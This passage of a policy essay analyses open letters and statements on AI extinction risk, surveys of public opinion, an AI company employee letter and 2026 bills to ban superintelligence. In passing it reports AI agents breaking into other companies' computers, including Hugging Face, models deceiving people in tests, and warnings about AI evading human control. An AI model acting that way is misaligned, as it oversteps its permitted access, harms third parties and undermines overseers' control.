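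These results answer the critics' claim about ordinary readers but not their claim about governments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the results don't show whether extinction warnings divert funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Critics made this kind of complaint about the Bletchley summit.

A longer and more personal warning may have a bigger effect. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, spoke at Harvard and took questions from the audience and from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of surveying the audience before and after the event. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of the chance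 that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

The people who knew least moved most:

| Familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
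| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Ten experts are too few to show that the talk made experts less worried, since only two of them changed their answers. The study also had no control group, and people answered the second survey minutes after listening for an hour to a persuasive speaker who was one of the researchers. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and 93 percent of them already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement before it began. Even so, 61 percent of the audience didn't change their estimates.

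An earlier study of the American and Dutch public, *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, likewise concluded that mass media items can make people more aware of existential risk from AI. It also found that people who had become more aware widely supported a government role in regulating AI.

Making people think a danger is more likely doesn't necessarily make them act. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaigning and policy organisations, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about extinction had the least potential to mobilise people in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most. The researchers suggest that extinction messages did poorly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and have trouble relating to a danger unlike anything in their own lives.

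*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is an obvious counterexample because it is widely thought to have influenced opinion. The researchers reply that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that millions of people remembered bombed cities. This is plausible, but their message test can't show which, if any, of the three explanations is right.

None of these experiments tested the effect of an open letter's distinctive feature, its list of signatories. To do that, researchers would show everyone the same sentence and tell only some of them who had signed it. YouGov's 2023 polling on the pause comes closest. One version of the question mentioned more than 1,000 signatories and another included an opposing view, but support hardly varied between them, which suggests that the number of signatories didn't impress people much.

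### The parallel with climate change

Researchers have studied messages about expert agreement far more thoroughly for climate change. The usual message is that 97 percent of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing global warming. Most people guess a much lower number. Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed in 2015 that correcting this guess works as a gateway. In their account, people who learn that scientists agree become more convinced that climate change is real and caused by humans, and more worried about it, which makes them more supportive of action.

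The first step of the gateway is well established. In a 2019 replication with more than 6,000 Americans, van der Linden and colleagues found that one sentence raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by about 16 points. The later steps are much weaker. *A 27-Country Test of Communicating the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, which Bojana Većkalov and colleagues published in 2024, had more than 10,000 participants. Its effects, in standard deviations, shrink at each stage:

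| What the researchers measured | Effect of the 97 percent message |
|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 |
| Beliefs about climate change | 0.06 to 0.09 |
| Worry | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 (not distinguishable from zero) |

Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studied how group loyalties shape people's views of science, had reached a similar conclusion after reanalysing the data from the original 2015 experiment. He argued that people who had read the message were not meaningfully more supportive of action than people who hadn't. He also pointed out that Americans had stayed about as divided as before despite years of campaigns publicising the scientific consensus. Defenders of the gateway belief model reply that the effect on policy is indirect. They also argue that small shifts matter when a message is cheap and reaches millions of people, which is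 reasonable if the shifts last.

Expert warnings may not move the public for long. In a 2022 study, Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood showed Americans articles about climate science and surveyed them over several waves. The articles made people's beliefs more accurate and increased their support for government action, including among Republicans, but these effects faded over the following weeks. Reading a sceptical opinion piece later also weakened the effects. An open letter would face both problems, because it gets only a few days of coverage and attracts a good deal of sceptical opinion.

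Superintelligence campaigners have another disadvantage, because AI experts don't agree the way climate scientists do. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median estimate was 5 percent and the average was 16 percent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 111 AI experts fell into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they may be unable to control.

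In some respects experts are less worried than the public. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to rate 71 possible developments in AI. The experts thought the developments more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. Accurately reporting expert opinion raises public concern about climate change, but it might reassure some people about AI. A list of signatories can't show what share of experts agree with the statement.

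### From opinion to influence

The organisers of the 2023 and 2025 statements hoped to create common knowledge, so a fair test would also measure what people think others believe. Rethink Priorities did this in April 2023. About 9 percent of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within ten years, but respondents guessed that 18 percent did, on average, with a median guess of 13. If many people had been hiding a fear they believed was rare, as in Kuran's account of preference falsification, the guesses should have been too low rather than somewhat too high. However, people may have been more candid about their neighbours' views than their own. The survey also predates the one-sentence 2023 statement and covered extinction rather than a ban, so the public might still underestimate how many others want superintelligence stopped.

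Legislators also need to know whether voters care enough to act on their opinion. In the AP-NORC survey, about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. But respondents rated each aim separately and could call all of them important, so the ratings don't show what they would give up for any of them, or whether they would vote against a candidate who disagreed.

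AI ranks low when people compare it with other problems. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States and Britain, in June 2025. AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Two years earlier, when Rethink Priorities asked Americans to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 42 percent chose nuclear war and 4 percent chose AI, fewer than chose asteroids.

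AI has become more prominent in politics since the 2025 survey, but largely through issues that affect voters more directly than superintelligence. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres featured in major races before the November 2026 midterms. A truck driver in Minnesota told them his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. A legislator who wants to regulate AI can appeal to voters like him without mentioning superintelligence, and would probably do better that way.

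A legislator who backs a prohibition on superintelligence therefore runs little risk of offending most voters, but can't expect many of them to notice. AI companies will notice, and they have far more at stake than the average voter. A politician of either party has room to take up the cause, because neither party has much of an advantage on the issue. In the AP-NORC survey, 39 percent of adults trust neither party to handle AI well, while 23 percent favor the Democrats and 21 percent the Republicans.

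Trippenbach and colleagues draw on political science research to argue that elites and institutions mostly decide the issues the public doesn't care much about. They conclude that campaigners should make voters care by talking about jobs and children. The same research also suggests that expert signatures can be useful without changing public opinion. For example, a senator's staff can use the list of names to find witnesses for a hearing.

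## The July 2026 letter from AI company employees

Few people on the 2025 list work for a company that might build superintelligence. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of such companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI (Jakub Pachocki), Anthropic (Jared Kaplan) and Meta (Shengjia Zhao). An employee's signature should be better evidence of alarm than an actor's if the employee might lose a promotion over it, but two of the employers approved of the statement, which probably reduced that risk for their staff.

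### An option to slow down

The signatories want the US government to back international work on the technical and governance tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI ...". They use "automated" to mean that AI systems do the research that produces their successors. They say that the leading companies think they may be close to this, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone can understand or control it. Competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone.

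The signatories don't ask anyone to slow down now. They think society may need "the option to buy time", and they want the means to do so in place before they are needed. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some journalists missed this distinction. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report, opens by describing a plea to Washington to slow AI down. Senator Hawley had similarly overstated the 2023 pause letter.

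Zvi Mowshowitz, who endorsed the text, attributes the number of signatures to its careful wording. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, he points out that people could sign without believing it was time to intervene or endorsing any particular view of the dangers. "Pacing" also sounds milder than "pause" or "shutdown". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was glad the statement existed but called it "softpedaling". He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models breaking out of test environments, while signatories meant machines that might wipe out humanity. He would have asked for an option to stop before automated research ran out of control. Mowshowitz also preferred that version but thought the word "stop" would have deterred many signatories.

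Soares has identified a real cost of the wording. As with the 2023 pause letter, the names don't show what each signatory fears.

Dean Ball, who had argued that the 2025 statement hid the drawbacks of a ban, was by then head of strategic futures at OpenAI and signed the letter. He didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for it. This fits his earlier position, since the employees wanted the methods worked out before anyone used them. But they didn't say what those methods should be, as the policy researcher Tim Fist pointed out.

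### Who signed

Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, gave the launch-day count. The statement's website later showed 1,171 names, and Mowshowitz counted 1,224 the day after the launch, which seems to be the latest exact figure. On the evening of the launch, the AI researcher Andrew Trask compared the names with the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn:

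| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

The LinkedIn totals probably include lawyers, sales staff and others who don't do research, so the share of researchers who signed must be higher. Mowshowitz thought senior people were much more likely to sign than the average employee. He found only one company conspicuously missing, Elon Musk's SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI.

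### What it cost a junior employee

When an employer endorses a petition, its employees can sign with little of the risk that would make their signatures informative. Anthropic declared its support for the petition, so an Anthropic engineer who signed was publicly agreeing with the chief executive. OpenAI agreed that the world might one day need to pace AI.

In the earlier example, 400 of 1,000 company researchers were sincere. Signing was risky, only 110 people signed, and a reader could be about 73 percent confident that any given signer was sincere. Suppose the employer's approval raises the signing rate to 40 percent among the sincere and 30 percent among everyone else. Now 160 sincere and 180 insincere people sign. The list is about three times as long, but a reader can be only 47 percent confident that any given signer is sincere.

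The signatures from Anthropic, where the largest share of staff signed, may therefore reveal the least about each signatory. But Anthropic also attracts people who worry about AI, and that alone could explain why a larger share of staff signed there than at Google. It is unclear how many of the first 1,134 signatories knew that their employers would approve. Altman said the day after the launch that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios' later *AI's manifesto war* (2026) credits OpenAI researchers, who might have been acting without instructions from management.

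Employees of Google and Meta had less protection. When CNN asked about the letter, Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond. The day the letter launched, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay that presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments. The letter and the essay don't strictly conflict, but Zhao and other Meta employees were supporting a brake on AI development while he argued for wider access.

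Many AI company employees own shares in their employer, which could lose value in a real slowdown. That gives them little reason not to sign, because one more name hardly changes the chance of a slowdown. Disapproval from friends and followers is a more immediate concern. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy expected "accelerationist followers" to dislike the decision to sign, and assured them of continued opposition to a permanent pause.

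The website carries 76 comments from signatories, all made in a personal capacity, and some go well beyond what their employers endorsed. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that people might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development".

### What it cost a chief executive

Amodei was repeating company policy. On 4 June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause, which Axios describes as a first for a frontier company. He wasn't risking his job by agreeing with his own firm, and he might gain from the proposal, since a pause that applied to every company would also stop rivals from overtaking Anthropic.

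He did take some risks. Anthropic was heading for a share sale, and investors might not like to hear that its main product might need to be slowed down. The Trump administration had also made the company suspend its two strongest models for several weeks that summer, so it had reason to avoid annoying officials. But the signatories had tactfully presented their request as an extension of "work already underway" to monitor new models. Mowshowitz interprets this phrase as a pitch to the White House.

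Amodei refused to sign the 2025 prohibition but signed this request nine months later. His decisions suggest that he takes the danger seriously enough to want a brake but won't commit to using it. Neither Altman nor Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is among the prominent signatories Mowshowitz lists, although Altman publicly supported the idea.

A few employees had already signed the call for a prohibition, including Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, who signed in 2025. No frontier company had endorsed that text, so Gao's signature on it is much stronger evidence of conviction than Gao's signature on the 2026 letter, which came with the comment that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Gao still worked at OpenAI in July 2026, so signing the call for a prohibition evidently didn't end Gao's career, although outsiders can't tell whether it harmed it in subtler ways.

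### The 2024 letter on the right to warn

Insiders were more careful to hide their names when they criticised their own employers. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Two years later, 350 OpenAI employees joined a list that their company supported. The texts differ in other ways, but the anonymous signatures are good evidence that employees expected open criticism to hurt them.

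The thirteen wanted companies to make four commitments, and by 2026 companies and legislators had met some of them:

| Demand | Progress |
|---|---|
| No contracts that forbid criticism over risks, and no loss of shares for speaking out | OpenAI began releasing former staff from such contracts in May 2024; Anthropic said that July that it would not use its own to silence safety concerns |
| An anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent body | California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel and pass reports to directors |
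| A culture of open criticism | Outsiders have no good way to check |
| No retaliation against staff who go public when other channels fail | Largely unmet; Senate Bill 53 protects reports to managers and authorities but not to the press |

The letter deserves only part of the credit. OpenAI backed down over its contracts before the letter appeared, after the news site Vox exposed them. California's legislators had already put whistleblower protections into Senate Bill 1047. The protections they eventually enacted are also narrow and mainly cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks.

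### Common knowledge and the government's response

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". This argument is stronger for the letter than it was for the 2025 statement, because a slowdown would depend on a few companies, and researchers at each of them can now see that senior people at the others share their worry and know that it is shared. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had also signed the 2024 letter under his own name, was glad to see a "consensus across labs". "Consensus" is too strong a word when about 4 percent of the staff signed, although many of the others may agree.

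It was unclear whether Washington would act on this knowledge. One reader of Mowshowitz's post thought that employee letters work when they put pressure on management and that this one was aimed at the wrong target. The reader cited November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. But pressure on management often fails too. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that in February 2026 more than 200 employees of the two companies publicly sided with Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Google later made its classified deal with the Pentagon anyway. Unlike the OpenAI staff in 2023, who could credibly threaten to leave, the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* made no threat.

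Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, found such letters very useful because officials don't know which problems matter, and credible public signals make it politically safer for them to act. The White House doesn't seem to have responded directly to the July letter. Altman had talked with White House officials about the need to pace AI, and Axios reported that he wanted the government to hold the tools and make the decisions.

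On 11 September, Amodei, Altman and Musk went further and called for an actual slowdown. When reporters asked President Trump about it two days later, he said "we can put guardrails" but blamed "negative forces" for raising "things that won't happen" (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Trump's allies also dismissed the executives' concerns as overblown or self-serving, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar 2026), and Congress was divided.

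On 29 September, the president announced an accord with AI company leaders that provides for internal and external reviews of the technology, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Reviews might reveal when a slowdown is needed, but they wouldn't give governments the way to slow the whole industry that the employees had requested.

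### The charge of hypocrisy

On 27 August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, published a separate letter about cyberattacks by AI, as Crellin (2026) reported in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*. They warned of a "limited window" to prepare. They wanted governments to fund cyber defence and give hospitals, water utilities and local authorities access to defensive AI, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*.

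J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, accuses the companies of fighting regulation and then crying for help "when the dangers they helped create come knocking". In Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter*, he says the companies spend millions on lobbyists to weaken or block safeguards. He argues that if the threat justifies urgent government action, it also justifies binding rules and independent oversight.

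Branch gives no breakdown of the millions. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), research from his organisation, found that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists now work on AI issues. That shows how much interest AI attracts, but the count can include lobbyists who work for hospitals or trade unions, and lobbyists who argue for regulation. The AI companies also differ on regulation. OpenAI and Google opposed Senate Bill 1047, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group that opposes strict state rules on AI. Anthropic endorsed Senate Bill 53 and gave $20 million to a group that campaigns for safeguards.

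The charge of costless signaling fits the August letter better than the July one. AI companies sell defensive software, so they stand to profit from asking governments to buy more of it. The employees in July asked for something that could restrain their own employers. Most of them also have no say in their companies' lobbying. Some employees who object to their company's conduct have resigned, as Jacob Coxon of Anthropic did, according to Public Citizen. But OpenAI endorsed the July request as a company, so it is fair to judge its sincerity by its lobbying.

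The companies usually say in their defence that none of them can slow down alone. Axios compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma. Two companies may both prefer slowing down together to racing, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race. Nolan reports that the AI companies therefore want a neutral body to verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules.

This is a reasonable defence of racing but a poor defence of lobbying against safety laws. A law that binds every American developer removes part of the dilemma, so a company that sincerely wanted to escape the dilemma should usually welcome such a law. It could still oppose a badly written bill, or worry that Chinese companies would be free to carry on. The defence also understates what companies can do. Altman said that OpenAI paused its model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July,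 so a company can stop alone, at least briefly. In his comment on the letter, Schulman suggested that companies start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved, and they could begin that work without slowing down.

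## What followed the 2025 statement in legislatures and governments

Within a year of the October 2025 statement, legislators in London and Washington introduced bills to ban superintelligence, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for safeguards on AI. No government had adopted a ban by early December 2026. It is unclear how much of this activity the statement caused, because AI became far more capable over the same period, and in the summer of 2026 AI agents broke into other companies' computers.

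### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The text closest to the statement is the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which a coalition of organisations launched on 4 March 2026. According to Hardin (2026), the coalition included faith groups, trade unions, conservative media voices and progressive campaigners. Members wrote the declaration at a series of workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it. Its principles come under five headings, from keeping humans in charge to holding AI companies responsible.

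The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* repeats the 2025 demand almost word for word. Its principle "No Superintelligence Race" calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and "broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably". The 2025 sentence, quoted at its launch in Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), has "will" instead of "can". The declaration's condition is easier to meet, because scientists might agree that a careful developer could build superintelligence safely even if they trusted no existing company to do so.

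The endorsers listed in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Future of Life Institute itself. A union has members and lobbyists, so its support is more useful to a legislator than an actor's signature. But the endorsers agreed only with "the spirit" of the principles, so a legislator can't count on any of them to back a particular bill. The campaign's own polling, reported in the declaration, found 69 percent of respondents in favour of the superintelligence clause.

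The institute also organised a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington in September 2026. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, spoke there on 15 September. Sanders and Steve Bannon, who had signed the 2025 statement, both attended an AI conference that week, presumably the assembly.

### Britain's debates and a bill

British campaigners were asking for a ban within weeks of the statement. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an article on the Labour Party news site LabourList, urged the government in December to make "the pursuit of superintelligence illegal". The House of Lords debated the subject twice in January 2026. The first debate, on 8 January, took up a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about AI systems that might evade human control, according to the official record, Hansard (2026).

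On 29 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked the government what plans it had to propose an international moratorium. According to Hansard (2026), the Bishop of Hereford and the Liberal Democrat Lord Strasburger supported one. Lord Tarassenko thought it unenforceable and suggested consulting on whether companies should be legally required to let the government test their models. Lord Markham, a Conservative, feared that a one-sided moratorium would let North Korea or al-Qaeda build superintelligence first. He argued that superintelligence would take fewer resources to build than a nuclear weapon and be easier to hide.

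Markham's claim about resources is doubtful as long as frontier companies rely on data centres that draw hundreds of megawatts, though methods that need fewer resources could make it true later. His objection also didn't fully answer Hunt, who had asked for an international agreement. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, praised the government's AI Security Institute and declined to speculate about legislation.

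Hunt thanked ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, for its support. The group had begun approaching British parliamentarians in December 2024. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 more than 125 of them backed its campaign for the government to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, the group also helped the Labour MP Alex Sobel draft an amendment to a cybersecurity bill in March. The amendment would have let ministers order data centres to shut down as a last resort and, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, could have put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time.

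On 8 September Sobel introduced a full ban, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the group drafted it with the help of Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. Under the draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, an AI system counts as superintelligent, however clever it is compared with people, if it can seriously damage British security because it can neutralise or get round the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police.

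Anyone who intentionally developed such a system, or recklessly risked doing so, could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. Neither good intentions nor compliance with a voluntary safety code would be a defence. The draft would also make it a crime to automate AI research to a substantial extent. Frontier companies already use AI for a growing share of their research, so this clause could stop work they are doing now.

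The bill has little chance of becoming law because it is a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* that these very rarely do. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government decided a ban wasn't the "right approach" but left open narrower measures on national security. ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

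### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Five days before Sobel introduced the British bill, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced an American one. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The two published the text on 23 September. It goes much further than the 2025 statement:

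| | October 2025 statement | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of superintelligence | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |
| End of the ban | When scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it | Never |
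| Other advanced AI | No restriction | An immediate pause, then federal approval before release |
| Enforcement | Left open | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence, up to 20 years in prison, and a "corporate death penalty" |
| Other countries | Left open | The US government would pursue international agreements |

Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* explains that under the "corporate death penalty", the government would shut down and dissolve a company. The sponsors modelled the prison terms on those for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

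The definition in the table comes from the sponsors' own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), which also covers any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's text more narrowly, as covering systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. On the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence. If the summary is accurate, the ban might cover a product already on sale, while no model on sale in 2026 meets the 2025 statement's definition. Dean Ball had predicted this problem when he argued that any legal definition of superintelligence would cover systems that people want.

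The second half of the definition, about disempowering humanity, is closer to the list of unacceptable harms that Max Tegmark proposed in his debate with Ball. The sponsors' summary uses the same example he did, the overthrow of the US government. This half of the definition doesn't require comparing AI with humans, but a court would still have to decide whether a system could do something it had never tried.

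The temporary pause would affect companies sooner than the ban. The pause covers systems whose training takes at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about twice as many to train GPT-4, so the threshold is below the level at which the 2023 letter asked laboratories to stop. The pause would end once the new department was fully staffed and had written its rules. Companies would then need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

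The department would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Some of today's models already deceive people in tests, so the department would have to decide how much deception would trigger the ban.

People who signed the 2025 statement could reasonably oppose this bill, because someone who wants superintelligence once it is safe can support a conditional prohibition but not a permanent one. Among Americans in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll who opposed building superhuman AI for now, fewer than half wanted to rule it out forever. A permanent ban removes Ball's worry about who would decide when to lift it, but to oversee less advanced systems, Sanders and Casar's bill would also create the kind of powerful approving body he feared.

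The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration in the spring but not the bill in September. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the sponsors for confronting the danger but preferred "a more measured approach". The two positions are consistent because the declaration's ban is conditional. Still, they show that a demand can lose support once someone writes down its terms and penalties, which was Ball's main complaint about the 2025 statement.

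Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, backed the bill by name in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report. Scholz thought the most likely outcome on the present course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". The bill would stop their employers from developing their next generation of models, so the two employees' support is better evidence of conviction than most of the signatures on the 2025 statement.

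Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called a ban "a profound mistake" that would delay medical breakthroughs and lower productivity (ITIF 2026). Casar replied to such worries that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he too hoped for medical breakthroughs. Others objected to a domestic pause without an international agreement. This objection is stronger because the bill would restrain American companies at once but only require the government to seek agreements with other countries.

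The Associated Press thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The bill's backers are also thinking about the next elections. Wu (2026) reports in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressives see a ban as a top priority for potential Democratic presidential candidates.

### Milder bills in Congress

Other members of Congress wanted to regulate advanced AI without banning superintelligence. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. According to Common Dreams, the bill would direct a federal agency to publish voluntary guidelines on using AI agents safely.

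Three stronger proposals were before Congress by early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would put a regulator inside the Commerce Department with the power to keep dangerous models off the market, and states could still enforce tougher rules of their own. They differ mainly in how much control the government would have:

| Proposal | Main backer | Distinctive terms |
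|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

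None of these proposals is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. Stuart Russell reads the 2025 statement as a requirement for adequate safety measures, and the MONITOR Act comes close to that. The SAFE AI Act's power to limit the pace of progress is closer to what AI company employees requested in July 2026.

### The UN week in September

Governments discussed the control of AI at length when the UN General Assembly opened. On Monday 21 September a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI (Aguirre 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). This is a looser aim than prohibiting superintelligence, and a government could support it while subsidising a company that hopes to build superintelligence.

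The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI. President Trump told the same assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" it. He described AI as a race that the United States was winning and said "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The signatories of the 2025 statement, by contrast, wanted governments to treat superintelligence as a danger.

On Wednesday, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic addressed the UN Security Council. "We could lose control of the future to AI," Altman said, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press report. Amodei wanted governments to agree on common tests and on ways to verify what models can do. Both executives promised to slow down if they saw a threat. But ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that both companies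 had released new models in the week after they first called for a slower pace.

The governments with the most advanced AI industries did not support global controls. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about control were no reason to pause development or build a "new global governance structure". Fu Cong, China's ambassador, wanted each country to choose its own AI technology and promoted open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Wide use of such models would make a ban on superintelligence hard to enforce.

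Britain was more receptive, although its government refused the campaigners a domestic ban. Two weeks after that refusal, the foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to put the control of AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global standards. Sobel had also argued for putting AI safety on the G20 agenda.

The Future of Life Institute's demands that week were more detailed than its 2025 statement. Anthony Aguirre, its president, asked every country to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and halt work on AI that improves itself. He did not ask for scientific consensus or a public vote of confidence. These demands would give a legislator much more detail to work from, though each would also add something signatories could disagree about.

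### The White House accord and OpenAI's proposed limits

On 29 September Trump and AI company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX later agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Auditors could catch a company that ignores its own rules, but the accord doesn't stop anyone from building superintelligence.

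The accord's title is misleading, because the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI. Trump had complained at the UN that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". An executive order signed on the same day as the accord tells federal agencies to adopt the new term but does not change the legal definition of AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). This is awkward for campaigners, because an American official who hears a demand to ban superintelligence may now take it as a demand to ban AI.

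On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed something closer to the 2025 statement. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing they have adequate safeguards (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026). They would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Altman had not signed the 2025 statement, but he now accepted a version of its first condition, that safety must come before further progress. His version doesn't require broad scientific agreement or public consent.

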